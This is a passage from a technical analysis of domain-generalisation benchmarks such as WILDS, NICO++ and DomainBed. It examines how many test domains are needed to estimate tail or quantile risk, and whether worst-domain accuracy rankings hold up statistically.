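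The choice of metric can reverse a comparison between sets of domains. In iWildCam, ERM's macro F1 falls from 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras to 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, but its average accuracy rises from 62.7% to 71.6%. Koh and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the share of empty photographs and partly to which species occur in each set.

It also matters how a metric weights domains. Zhang and colleagues separate two versions of accuracy over $K$ test domains, where domain $k$ has $N_k$ examples and accuracy $A_k$:

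$$\text{Average}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k,\qquad \text{Overall}=\frac{\sum_k N_kA_k}{\sum_k N_k}$$

GlobalWheat averages accuracy across sessions, so that a session with many images doesn't count for more than a session with few. Overall accuracy is computed over pooled images, which in iWildCam would give a camera with 8,494 photographs as much weight as 44 cameras with the median number.

Four of the ten official metrics measure worst-case or tail performance. CivilComments measures accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight demographic groups, and uses the lowest result. FMoW uses accuracy in the worst of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. PovertyMap measures the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth separately in urban and rural areas, and uses the lower figure. Amazon uses the 10th percentile of accuracy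 across reviewers.

Only the Amazon metric measures tail performance across domains absent from training. CivilComments, FMoW and PovertyMap each report performance on the worst group from a short, fixed list, and every group on that list also appears in the training data. FMoW tests on later years and PovertyMap on new countries, but neither metric reports performance on the worst year or country.

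The iWildCam metric is sensitive to performance on rare species, which are a tail over classes. It can stay high when a model fails at one camera if other cameras photograph the same species. Measuring the tail over cameras, hospitals or scaffolds requires a separate calculation using the results on each domain.

### NICO++

Zhang and colleagues see leave-one-domain-out testing as a compromise researchers make because their datasets have too few domains. They argue that a benchmark should test each trained model on several domains, because a model in use may receive many kinds of data. They built NICO++ to allow this with ordinary photographs.

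The dataset has 232,400 photographs of 80 categories, such as dogs, bicycles and cactuses. Ten common domains apply to every category: grass, water, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each category also has ten domains of its own, which may be an action, a colour, a camera angle or an accompanying object. Zhang and colleagues searched the web for more than 32,000 combinations of a category and a phrase, such as "dog sitting on grass". They downloaded over a million images and kept those for which two annotators agreed on both the category and the domain.

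The dataset has 810 domains: ten common to all categories, plus ten for each of the 80 categories. That total is misleading for measuring a tail, because a domain that exists only for dogs can test how well a model recognises dogs but can't give an accuracy on the full 80-way task to compare with the model's accuracy on grass. Only the ten common domains allow this comparison, and six of them were public when the paper appeared.

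The common domains also overlap in meaning. A single photograph can show a poorly lit outdoor scene in winter, and "dim" is close to "dark". These domains describe aspects of a picture, whereas the cameras in iWildCam are separate objects that one could sample individually.

In the official test, each model trains on four of the public domains and is scored on the other two, so three models cover all six. Zhang and colleagues use the standard deviation of accuracy across domains to measure consistency, and note that it means little in leave-one-domain-out testing because a different model produces each accuracy. Their main results have the same weakness, because the six accuracies come from three models with different training domains. ERM's accuracies are 81.89% on autumn, 79.76% on rock, 72.42% on dim, 82.31% on grass, 76.80% on outdoor and 71.01% on water, and the reported standard deviation,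 4.39, matches the spread of all six. In additional experiments, they train on six common domains and test one model on the other four.

### How NICO++ measures the shift between domains

Zhang and colleagues also try to measure how much domains differ so they can compare datasets. They divide this difference into covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in the rule that connects inputs to labels.

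Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two classifiers, and let $L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)$ and $L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)$ be the share of training and test images on which they disagree. Covariate shift is the largest possible gap between these shares, over all pairs of classifiers in a set $\mathcal{H}$:

$$M_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\left|L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)\right|$$

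If the two sets of images follow the same distribution, every pair of classifiers disagrees equally often on both, and the measure is 0. If the images have nothing in common and $\mathcal{H}$ includes every classifier, some pair agrees on all the training images and disagrees on all the test images, so the measure is 1. Zhang and colleagues estimate the measure by jointly training two networks to make the gap between their disagreement rates on the two sets as large as possible.

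Concept shift compares the correct labelling rule in the training domains, $f_{\text{tr}}$, with the correct rule in the test domains, $f_{\text{te}}$. It is the share of images that the rules label differently, and the larger version takes whichever set of images gives the higher share:

$$M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}=\max\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\;L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\}$$

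The smaller version, $M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}$, takes the minimum instead. Zhang and colleagues consider a benchmark good if it has high covariate shift, which makes the task hard, and low concept shift, which makes it solvable. They report these estimates:

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller version | Concept shift, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 ± 0.053 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
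| DomainNet | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 ± 0.041 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| OfficeHome | 0.238 ± 0.049 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 ± 0.031 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

NICO++ has the highest covariate shift in the table, but its lead over PACS is well within the error ranges. Zhang and colleagues call the values for NICO++, PACS and DomainNet comparable. Changing the background can apparently alter the inputs about as much as changing the style. The gap in concept shift is much larger than the error ranges. In a wider comparison, iWildCam has low covariate shift (0.134) and high concept shift (0.569).

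The concept-shift figures are hard to take literally. A value of 0.537 for PACS would mean that the correct label changes for about half of the images between one pair of styles and another. That is implausible, and it conflicts with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's view that style doesn't change the correct label. The high value comes from how Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling rules. Because the true $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ are unknown, they train one network on each set of domains and use those networks instead. A network trained on photographs and art may mislabel a sketch because its training data contained no sketches, and the measure then counts this error as a change in the labelling rule.

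Their theory offers a check. Write $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}(h)$ for the error of a classifier $h$ on the training and test domains. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{te}}(h)\ge M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}-M_{\text{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}(h)$$

Their estimates for PACS imply that a classifier that fits the training domains perfectly would have a test error of at least 0.537 − 0.325, or about 21%. ERM's average error on PACS is only 14.3% in the 2020 version of the DomainBed paper. The experiments differ, since DomainBed trains on three domains rather than two and starts from a pretrained network, but training does not change the correct labels of the pictures. The estimates are better understood as measuring how poorly a network trained on some domains does on others, which mixes the two kinds of shift they are supposed to separate.

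NICO++ gives steadier results than the older datasets. ERM's accuracy has a standard deviation across random seeds of 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 points on PACS. The lower variation makes it easier to detect a difference between two algorithms on the same domains, but it doesn't show how they would perform on other domains.

### Test domains for one trained model

Estimating the risk distribution requires one fixed model and many independent test domains. Ranking the benchmarks by their number of such domains gives a quite different order from ranking them by number of images.

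| Dataset | Test domains for one trained model |
|---|---|
| Any DomainBed dataset | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 1 |
| NICO++ | 2 in the official test, 4 in additional experiments |
| PovertyMap | 4 or 5 countries |
| FMoW | 5 regions, all of them also in training |
| RxRx1 | fewer than 18 batches |
| GlobalWheat | fewer than 29 sessions, in at most 6 countries |
| iWildCam | 48 cameras |
| Py150 | fewer than 3,121 repositories |
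| OGB-MolPCBA | tens of thousands of scaffolds |

CivilComments is missing because its test groups are not new, and Amazon because of the conflicting counts, though it certainly has many reviewers.

DomainBed's entry is 1 because each held-out domain has its own model. GlobalWheat's count probably overstates its number of independent domains, since imaging sessions in the same country may share wheat varieties, growing conditions and equipment. The number of countries may be a better estimate. NICO++ also has a more flexible test in which each category has its own six test domains. One model is then tested on 480 combinations of category and domain, with 50 images each, but every combination contains a single category and many share a common domain such as grass.

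Among the image datasets, iWildCam has the most test domains, but the worst tenth of them is still only about five cameras.

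## What can four or six test domains reveal about a quantile?

Eastwood and colleagues compare quantiles of risk on camera-trap and molecule datasets, but not on the DomainBed datasets. With 4 or 6 domains, they write, "it is not possible to meaningfully compare tail or quantile performance". The statistical reason is simple, and it is easiest to see under better conditions than any benchmark offers. Suppose a tester draws $m$ domains independently from the domain distribution $Q$ and learns one fixed predictor's risk on each of them exactly, as if every domain supplied unlimited examples.

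### The largest of a few risks

Write $q_\alpha$ for the predictor's true quantile risk at level $\alpha$, and $R_1,\dots,R_m$ for its risks on the tested domains. A randomly drawn domain has a risk below $q_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$. The draws are independent, so all $m$ risks fall below $q_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha^m$. The largest observed risk therefore reaches the quantile with probability

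$$\Pr\left(\max_i R_i \ge q_\alpha\right) = 1-\alpha^m$$

This holds for any continuous risk distribution, whatever its shape. If the distribution has jumps, the probability can only be higher.

| Test domains | Maximum reaches the 0.5 quantile | 0.9 quantile | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 19% | 4% |
| 6 | 98% | 47% | 26% | 6% |
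| 48 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 91% | 38% |

With four domains, the worst observed risk is more likely than not to lie below the true 0.9 quantile. If a classifier fails at one camera in ten, four randomly chosen cameras will include none where it fails 66% of the time. Even the 48 test cameras of iWildCam, which are plenty for the 0.9 quantile, will probably include none with a risk above the 0.99 quantile.

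With four domains, even the true median can fall outside the range of observed risks. All four risks land on the same side of the median with probability $2\times0.5^4 = 0.125$, so the range from best to worst domain contains it only 87.5% of the time. With six domains, the range contains it 97% of the time.

Results on four domains are better evidence of a bad tail than of a good one. When four domains are drawn at random, two or more of their risks exceed the 0.9 quantile only about 5% of the time. A tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the 0.9 quantile is no lower than the second-highest risk observed, so bad results on two of the four domains are real evidence of a bad tail. Good results on all four reveal very little about the worst tenth of domains.

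### How many domains a bound requires

A tester who wants to say "on 90% of domains, the risk is no higher than this" could quote the largest observed risk. To be 95% confident in that statement, they need enough domains that $\alpha^m\le0.05$, or

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\alpha}$$

This gives 29 domains for the 0.9 quantile, 59 for the 0.95 quantile and 299 for the 0.99 quantile, or roughly three divided by the share of domains above the quantile. The formula can also be solved for the highest quantile that a given number of domains can bound at 95% confidence. The worst of four risks bounds the 0.47 quantile, slightly below the median. The worst of six bounds the 0.61 quantile, and the worst of 48 bounds the 0.94 quantile. No number of domains is enough for $\alpha=1$. If the risk distribution is continuous, the largest observed risk is always below the distribution's upper limit.

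Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit, and the general method goes back to work by Samuel Wilks in the early 1940s. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a chapter of statistical tables that credits Wilks, lists the sample size needed to be, say, 95% sure that a given share of a population lies above the smallest value in a random sample. The same sample sizes apply to the share below the largest value. The population only has to have a continuous distribution.

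A second calculation gives much smaller numbers, and it is easy to confuse the two. Draw $m$ test domains and then one more. By symmetry, each of the $m+1$ domains is equally likely to have the highest risk, so the new domain is worse than everything tested with probability

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

The probability that the risk on a new domain exceeds the maximum over the test domains is 20% for four test domains, 14% for six and 2% for 48. With nine, it is 10%, but the maximum reaches the 0.9 quantile only 61% of the time, so nine domains are too few to bound that quantile reliably. The 10% is an average over all the sets of nine domains that the tester might have drawn. If a set includes a very bad domain, its maximum exceeds the risk on nearly every other domain, but the maximum is much lower if the set contains only easy ones.

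Proschan drew this distinction for normally distributed data, between intervals that contain a given share of the population on average and intervals that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of samples. A hospital that joins at random and wants to know its own risk can use the first kind. A regulator who has to approve one classifier based on one set of test hospitals needs the second, stricter kind, which requires 29 domains instead of nine.

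### Why software still prints a 0.9 quantile

Spreadsheets and programming libraries can compute a 0.9 quantile from only four numbers. NumPy and R, for example, interpolate linearly by default, placing the $\alpha$-quantile of $m$ sorted values at position $1+(m-1)\alpha$. For four values and $\alpha=0.9$, this is position 3.7, so the output is the third value plus 70% of the distance to the fourth.

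The interpolated value cannot exceed the largest observed risk, so it reaches the true quantile less often than the maximum does. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it reaches the true 0.9 quantile 15% of the time, compared with 34% for the maximum.

Without interpolation, the quantile of four observed risks is the maximum at every level above 0.75, so the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 quantiles are all the same number.

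One can get a different answer by assuming something about the shape of the tail. In training, Eastwood and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed risk with a small bell curve and averages the curves. The estimated distribution then extends past the largest observed risk. How far it extends depends on the width of the bell curves, called the bandwidth, and they point out that each rule for choosing it encodes an assumption about how heavy the tail is. They use two such rules. With $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the observed risks and IQR for their interquartile range, the rules are

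$$h_{\text{Gaussian}}=\left(\frac{4}{3m}\right)^{1/5}\hat\sigma,\qquad h_{\text{Silverman}}=m^{-1/5}\min\left(\hat\sigma,\frac{\text{IQR}}{1.34}\right)$$

ERM's results on PACS illustrate how much the choice matters. Its error rates are 2.8% on photographs, 15.3% on art, 19.2% on cartoons and 20.7% on sketches. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that all four came from one model and that the four styles were random draws. Five ways of estimating the quantiles then give these results:

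| Method | 0.9 quantile of error | 0.99 quantile of error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient observed value | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Linear interpolation | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| Bell curves, Silverman's rule | 23.7% | 28.7% |
| Normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation | 24.9% | 33.4% |
| Bell curves, Gaussian rule | 26.1% | 33.6% |

The estimates of the 0.99 quantile differ by 13 percentage points. The four error rates can't be used to choose between them, because all the information above 20.7% comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

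A tester who assumes a normal distribution can compute a confidence bound from four values. The standard 95% upper bound on the 0.9 quantile is 4.16 standard deviations above the mean, which for PACS is an error of 48%. (The version that holds only on average is 29%.) The bound is valid only if the normal assumption is right, and four values are far too few to check it. Even if the assumption is right, the bound is not very informative, because 48% is more than twice the classifier's worst observed error of 20.7%.

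Interpolation or smoothing also affects results from larger sets of domains. Eastwood and colleagues report that ERM's risk on the 48 iWildCam test cameras is 4.99 at the 0.99 quantile and 5.25 at the maximum. By their own definition, the two should be equal, because with 48 values every quantile level above 47/48 gives the maximum. The 4.99 must therefore come from interpolation or smoothing. If the cameras are random draws, there is a 62% chance that the true 0.99 quantile is above 5.25, so the adjustment probably moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

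### Few examples and few domains

So far the tester has known each domain risk exactly. In practice, they estimate it from $n$ examples, which introduces a second error. The two are easiest to separate for the mean. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the domain risk over $Q$, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of the loss within a domain. The mean over $m$ domains with $n$ examples each then has the variance

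$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

More examples per domain shrink only the second term. For ERM on PACS, with about 2,000 test images per domain, the second term contributes roughly 0.4 points to the standard error of the mean. The first term contributes about 4 points, again treating the styles as random draws. Ten times as many images would reduce the 0.4 points to just over 0.1 but leave the 4 points unchanged. DomainBed's published standard error of 0.2 points does not include the first term.

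Testing too few domains tends to make the maximum error rate too low, because the bad domains are missing from the sample, while testing too few examples per domain tends to make it too high, because the domain that looks worst is often one whose sample happened to contain unusually hard examples. If 48 cameras all had a true error rate of 30% and supplied 100 photographs each, the worst observed error rate would typically be around 40%. A tester cannot rely on the two errors to cancel, since their sizes depend on different things.

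The convergence theorem of Eastwood and colleagues keeps the two errors apart as $\epsilon_1$, which more examples reduce, and $\epsilon_2$, which only more domains reduce. Its simplified version, an equality up to these two errors, is too strong if taken literally. With unlimited photographs from four cameras, $\epsilon_1$ would be zero, and the estimate would have to equal one particular population quantile exactly, whichever four cameras the tester happened to draw. The full theorem proves only one direction:

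$$F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha-\epsilon_2)\le \hat F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)+\epsilon_1$$

Here $\hat F^{-1}_{T_f}$ is the quantile function estimated from the observed domains. The bound limits how far the estimate can fall below the true quantile, which is the error that matters for safety.

The size of $\epsilon_2$ depends on whether the domains also served to choose the predictor. For a predictor fixed in advance, a standard result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is enough. Let $F$ be the true share of domains with risk up to $t$, and $\hat F$ the observed share among the $m$ domains. Then

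$$\Pr\left(\sup_t|F(t)-\hat F(t)|>\epsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.68 for four domains, 0.55 for six and 0.20 for 48. With four domains, the inequality guarantees only that the estimated 0.9 quantile is at least as high as the true 0.22 quantile. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 takes 185 domains, far more than 29, because the inequality covers every quantile level at once.

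During training, the algorithm chooses the predictor by looking at its risks on the training domains, so the bound must hold for every predictor it could have chosen. Eastwood and colleagues use the inequality as one step in a proof of this, and the price is high. Apart from the error within domains, the probability of failure in their bound is at most

$$8\,\mathcal{N}\,e^{-m\epsilon^2/64}$$

for common estimators of the risk distribution. $\mathcal{N}$ is a covering number: roughly, how many noticeably different risk distributions the estimator could produce. Even in the best case, $\mathcal{N}=1$, the bound gives no information at 95% confidence with fewer than 325 domains, and $\epsilon=0.1$ requires more than 32,000. With the 243 training cameras of iWildCam, it is therefore empty.

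Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, and an empty bound does not mean that the method fails. Eastwood and colleagues say that $\alpha$ needs many domains to match the true quantile precisely, but that with few domains it still controls how cautious the predictor is. They also tested the effect of the number of domains in a simulation of their linear model, where they know $Q$. With 1,000 domains and 200,000 examples in each, the estimated quantiles were close to the true ones. With fewer domains, the estimates were less accurate, even though examples were still abundant.

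### Guarantees for an unseen domain

Several statistical methods give guarantees for a new domain without assuming a shape for the risk distribution, but these guarantees are either weaker than we would like or require many more than four domains.

Most of them build on conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of possible answers, or an interval, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The basic method treats all examples as interchangeable, but examples grouped by hospital or classroom are not. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adapts the method to grouped data, and calls the result hierarchical conformal prediction. The paper's example is predicting the test score of a child in a classroom that supplied no data.

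1. Train a model on some of the groups and keep the other $m$ groups for calibration.
2. Give every calibration example a score for how far the model's prediction was from the truth.
3. Give each calibration group a weight of $1/(m+1)$, divided equally among its examples. Assign the remaining $1/(m+1)$ to an infinitely large score, which stands in for the unseen group.
4. For 90% coverage, take the 0.9 quantile of these weighted scores as a threshold. For a new example, output every answer whose score would not exceed it.

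The resulting set has at least a 90% probability of containing the right answer for a random example from a new group. Both the groups and the examples within each group have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

With $m$ calibration groups, the infinite score has weight $1/(m+1)$, which is also the probability that a new domain is the worst so far. If this weight is more than 10%, the threshold for 90% coverage is infinite and the model outputs every possible answer. A useful result therefore requires at least nine calibration groups for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Four groups can support at most 80% coverage and six at most 86%. At these limits, the threshold equals the largest score of any calibration example, so one badly mispredicted child can make all the intervals very wide.

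A simulation in the same paper shows that extra examples from each group can add little. Lee and colleagues compare their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, with several from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), one of which keeps a single random example from each calibration group and discards the rest. With 50 calibration groups of five examples, that method used a fifth of the data, yet its intervals were almost exactly as wide on average as those of hierarchical conformal prediction (3.85 against 3.84). Both methods came close to their 80% target. Discarding the data did make the width vary about 1.7 times as much from one trial to the next.

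Coverage is an average over groups, so it can hide poor tail performance. A classifier whose sets always contain the right answer in nine hospitals out of ten, and never in the tenth, has 90% coverage. Double Conformal, a variant from the 2018 paper, comes closer to a statement about domains. It takes a high quantile of the scores within each group and then a high quantile of those values across groups. Because it splits the permitted error between the two steps, 90% coverage requires 19 groups with at least 19 examples in each.

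Later work relaxes other conditions. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows the tester to have some observations from the test group already, so the problem is no longer strictly domain generalisation, and it still aims at average coverage.

In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) object to averaging over domains and instead try to limit the share of domains on which a predictor fails. Their models also output sets of labels, and a predictor fails on a domain if, for any label, its sets omit that label in at least a share $\gamma$ of the cases where it is correct. In their medical example, each patient is a domain, and a predictor fails on a patient if it misses one of that patient's diseases too often. This gives a guarantee about the tail, because keeping the share of failed domains below 10% is nearly the same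 as keeping the 0.9 quantile of the miss rate below $\gamma$.

They prove that the observed share of failures lies within $\epsilon$ of the true share, for all predictors in a class at once and with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of training domains is of the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of domains for which the class contains a predictor for every possible pattern of successes and failures. A class that can produce any pattern can fit the training domains even when that fit gives no information about new ones. For linear predictors with one input feature, $d$ is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more features, $d$ is infinite, so no number of training domains is enough for this type of guarantee.

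Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a guarantee by restricting the domains, which a worst-case guarantee also requires. They assume that the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution in every domain, whose covariance changes between domains only by a scale factor. The required number of domains then grows with the square of the number of labels. For two labels, ten features, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 5,500 if the unstated constant in the formula is 1. These results also assume unlimited examples from each training domain.

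Much of that requirement comes from covering every predictor that training might select. The earlier arithmetic still applies to one finished predictor tested on fresh domains. If the predictor succeeds on all of 29 random domains, one can be 95% confident that it succeeds on at least 90% of domains. If it fails on one, the same conclusion requires 46 domains in total. Quantile risk control, another family of methods, puts a confidence band around the whole distribution of losses and uses the band to bound the quantiles. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a band when each domain's risk counts as one observation.

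| Guarantee | Fewest domains | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction, 90% coverage | 9 for calibration | average over domains |
| Double Conformal, 90% coverage | 19 for calibration | average over domains |
| Largest risk bounds the 0.9 quantile | 29 for testing | one fixed predictor, 95% confidence |
| Confidence band of ±0.1 around the risk distribution | 185 for testing | one fixed predictor, all quantile levels, 95% confidence |
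| Set-valued linear predictors, failures within 0.1 | about 5,500 for training | two labels, ten features, restricted domains |
| Convergence theorem with a level error of 0.1 | over 32,000 for training | every predictor that training could choose |

All of these are more than any DomainBed dataset has.

### How real benchmarks differ from the favourable case

Real tests rarely meet the conditions this arithmetic assumes. In DomainBed and Camelyon17, each trained model is tested on only one domain, so the chance that its risk there reaches the model's 0.9 quantile is 10%, compared with 34% for four domains and 47% for six.

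The domains are also not random draws, which can help the tester. Because Rotated MNIST includes both ends of its range, its six angles probably contain the worst angle between 0° and 75°, which six random angles would almost certainly miss. Camelyon17's test hospital was also chosen deliberately, for its distinctive images. Choosing hard cases is a sensible way to look for failures when testers know where failures are likely. But the result can't be assigned to a quantile level, because nobody knows what share of hospitals would be easier than the one chosen.

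Similar domains provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and the tester must also allow for noise in each estimated risk. Reusing domains adds another problem. Researchers have tested methods on the same four PACS styles for years and kept the ones that did well, so the predictor is no longer fixed before the test. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With this correction, bounding the 0.9 quantile for whichever of DomainBed's fourteen algorithms someone picks after seeing the results would require 54 random domains instead of 29, even if each algorithm supplied a single model to test on every domain.

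The same problem affects Eastwood and colleagues' proposal for meeting the assumption of random domains. They suggest training a model with the desired $\alpha$ on data from 100 randomly selected US hospitals, then using it in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about $\alpha$. But a model trained on all 100 hospitals is likely to have lower risks there than elsewhere. Training on 71 of the hospitals and holding back the other 29 would give a 95% confidence bound on the 0.9 quantile, provided that each of the 29 has enough labelled cases to measure its risk well.

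## Can algorithms be ranked by their accuracy on the worst domain?

Ranking two algorithms looks easier than bounding a quantile. Both face the same test domains, so the tester only needs to know which algorithm does better on the worst of them, not how common such domains are. PACS offers a simple case. Yeom and colleagues reprint DomainBed's 2021 accuracies for each held-out style:

| Algorithm | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average | Worst |
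|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 | 79.3 |
| CORAL | 88.3 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | 83.5 | 79.1 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 78.3 |

CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, has the highest average accuracy, and ERM has the highest accuracy on the worst domain. GroupDRO ranks last on both measures, although it is designed to improve the worst case among its training domains.

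### Error bars on the PACS ranking

ERM beats CORAL by 0.5 points on sketches, the worst domain. The standard error of ERM's accuracy there is 1.0 points, and CORAL's accuracy also has a standard error, so the order could easily be due to chance.

CORAL's lead in average accuracy is better supported. ERM's average has a standard error of 0.2 points. If CORAL's standard error is about the same, its 0.7-point lead is roughly 2.5 standard errors of the difference. This falls short of the 2.8 or so that the usual 5% test requires with only three runs per algorithm.

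The 2020 version of the paper by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz serves as a partial replication, with these accuracies and standard errors:

| Algorithm | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 97.8 ± 0.0 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 85.7 ± 0.5 |
| CORAL | 87.7 ± 0.6 | 79.2 ± 1.1 | 97.6 ± 0.0 | 79.4 ± 0.7 | 86.0 ± 0.2 |
| GroupDRO | 86.4 ± 0.3 | 79.9 ± 0.8 | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 84.1 ± 0.4 |

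Here CORAL is more accurate on the worst domain too, by 79.2% to 77.9%, and the worst domain for both algorithms is cartoons instead of sketches. The 1.3-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7, so this ranking is no more reliable than the opposite ranking from 2021. CORAL's 0.3-point lead in average accuracy is also smaller than its standard error.

GroupDRO's accuracy on sketches is 72.1% in one version and 78.3% in the other. The difference is almost nine times the standard error reported in 2020. That standard error is very rough because it was estimated from three runs, and it doesn't account for changes to the code or tuning that may have been made between versions.

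The rule for selecting models affects the ranking just as much. With training-domain validation, GroupDRO ranks eighth of the nine algorithms in the 2020 version by worst-domain accuracy on PACS. With the test-domain oracle, which chooses from the same random search, it ranks second, because its accuracy on sketches rises from 72.1% to 80.6%. MLDG, a method that simulates domain shifts during training, moves from seventh to first.

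### Comparing minima across models and domains

Each held-out style has its own model, so the lowest of the four accuracies is the worst result of a training procedure, not of any single classifier someone could use.

Two algorithms can also have their minima on different domains. RC-Align, the method that Yeom and colleagues propose, scores 79.9% on cartoons and 81.3% on sketches, while ERM scores 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches. RC-Align's minimum is 0.6 points higher than ERM's, but this compares RC-Align on cartoons with ERM on sketches. On cartoons, RC-Align scores 0.9 points lower than ERM.

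More often, most or all of the algorithms have the same worst domain. In DomainBed's 2021 results, all fourteen algorithms do worst on LabelMe in VLCS and on clip art in OfficeHome. Twelve do worst on sketches in PACS, and eleven do worst on camera location L46 in TerraIncognita. Ranking algorithms by their minimum accuracy on PACS is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy on sketches, which discards the results on the other three domains.

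It also matters why that one domain is hard. Yeom and colleagues test algorithms on a version of PACS with rare classes, where ERM's average accuracy is 97.1%, so high that all four styles were probably in the training data. ERM gets 95.8% on sketches, which suggests that sketches are easy to learn and that the low score in DomainBed comes from their absence in training. In the corresponding version of VLCS, ERM's worst-domain accuracy is only 53.6%. Some of that must be due to the rare classes, but one VLCS domain seems likely to stay hard even with training data from it, so low worst-domain accuracy on VLCS is weak evidence about domain shift.

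### How noise lowers the minimum

Suppose an algorithm has the same true accuracy $A$ on four domains, and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The average of the four measurements is correct in expectation, but the minimum is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{e}\hat A_e\right]\approx A-1.03\,s$$

The shortfall is 0.56 standard errors with two domains, about one with four and 1.27 with six. It shrinks when one domain is clearly worse than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which domain comes last. In the 2020 results, CORAL's accuracies on cartoons and sketches are nearly tied, at 79.2% and 79.4%. If these were its true accuracies, the minimum would average 78.8% over repeats of the study with the same standard errors.

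This bias does not cancel when a tester compares two algorithms, because it is larger for the one whose results vary more. If four domains are equally hard, an algorithm with a standard error of 2 points on each will have a measured minimum that is about 2 points too low on average. For an equally accurate algorithm with a standard error of 0.5 points, the minimum will be only about half a point too low. A lab could raise its minimum simply by averaging over more runs, because much of $s$ comes from the number of runs. The penalty therefore doesn't only reflect erratic training, which arguably deserves it.

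Papers also differ in how they compute the minimum over domains. Some average each domain's accuracy over runs and then take the lowest average, as in the PACS tables above. Others take the lowest domain accuracy in each run and then average, which can never give a higher number. In Yeom and colleagues' long-tailed PACS results, Fish, a method that encourages the training domains to pull the network in similar directions, scores 95.5% the first way and 95.2% the second. CDANN scores 94.9% and 94.5%. ERM scores 95.8% both ways, apparently because its worst domain is the same in every run. A reader who compares minima from two papers without checking how each computed them could mistake this difference for an improvement.

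Some leads on the worst domain are larger than the noise. On the long-tailed version of OfficeHome, RC-Align's worst-domain accuracy is 75.4% ± 0.1, and the next best is CORAL's, at 72.7% ± 0.6. On the long-tailed version of TerraIncognita, RC-Align has the best average, but another method's worst-domain accuracy is 1.1 points higher, with error bars of 0.4 and 0.7. That reversal is as doubtful as the one on PACS.

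### What four domains can establish about a difference

The error bars discussed so far describe reruns on the same domains. To claim that CORAL would also beat ERM on other domains, one has to treat the domains themselves as the observations. The simplest way is a sign test, which counts the domains on which each algorithm wins. If neither had an advantage, each domain would be like a coin toss. With four domains, the most extreme result is four wins out of four, and the chance of a clean sweep by either algorithm is

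$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.125$$

A comparison on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome or TerraIncognita alone therefore cannot have a two-sided p-value below 0.125, however large the differences in accuracy. On DomainNet, which has six domains, the p-value can be as low as 0.031, but only if one algorithm wins on all six. On PACS, CORAL wins on art and photographs and ERM wins on cartoons and sketches, so the p-value is 1.

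Other tests use the size of the differences and can give smaller p-values, but they require an assumption about how the differences vary between domains. Four differences are too few to check that assumption.

Pooling datasets looks more promising. In the 2021 results, CORAL beats ERM on 13 of the four datasets' 16 domains, loses on two and ties on one, which gives a p-value of 0.007. There are three reasons for caution. Two of the 13 wins are by only 0.1 points. The results within a dataset are not independent, because the models share training domains. CORAL was also singled out because it did best of thirteen alternatives to ERM, and correcting for that choice raises the p-value to about 0.10.

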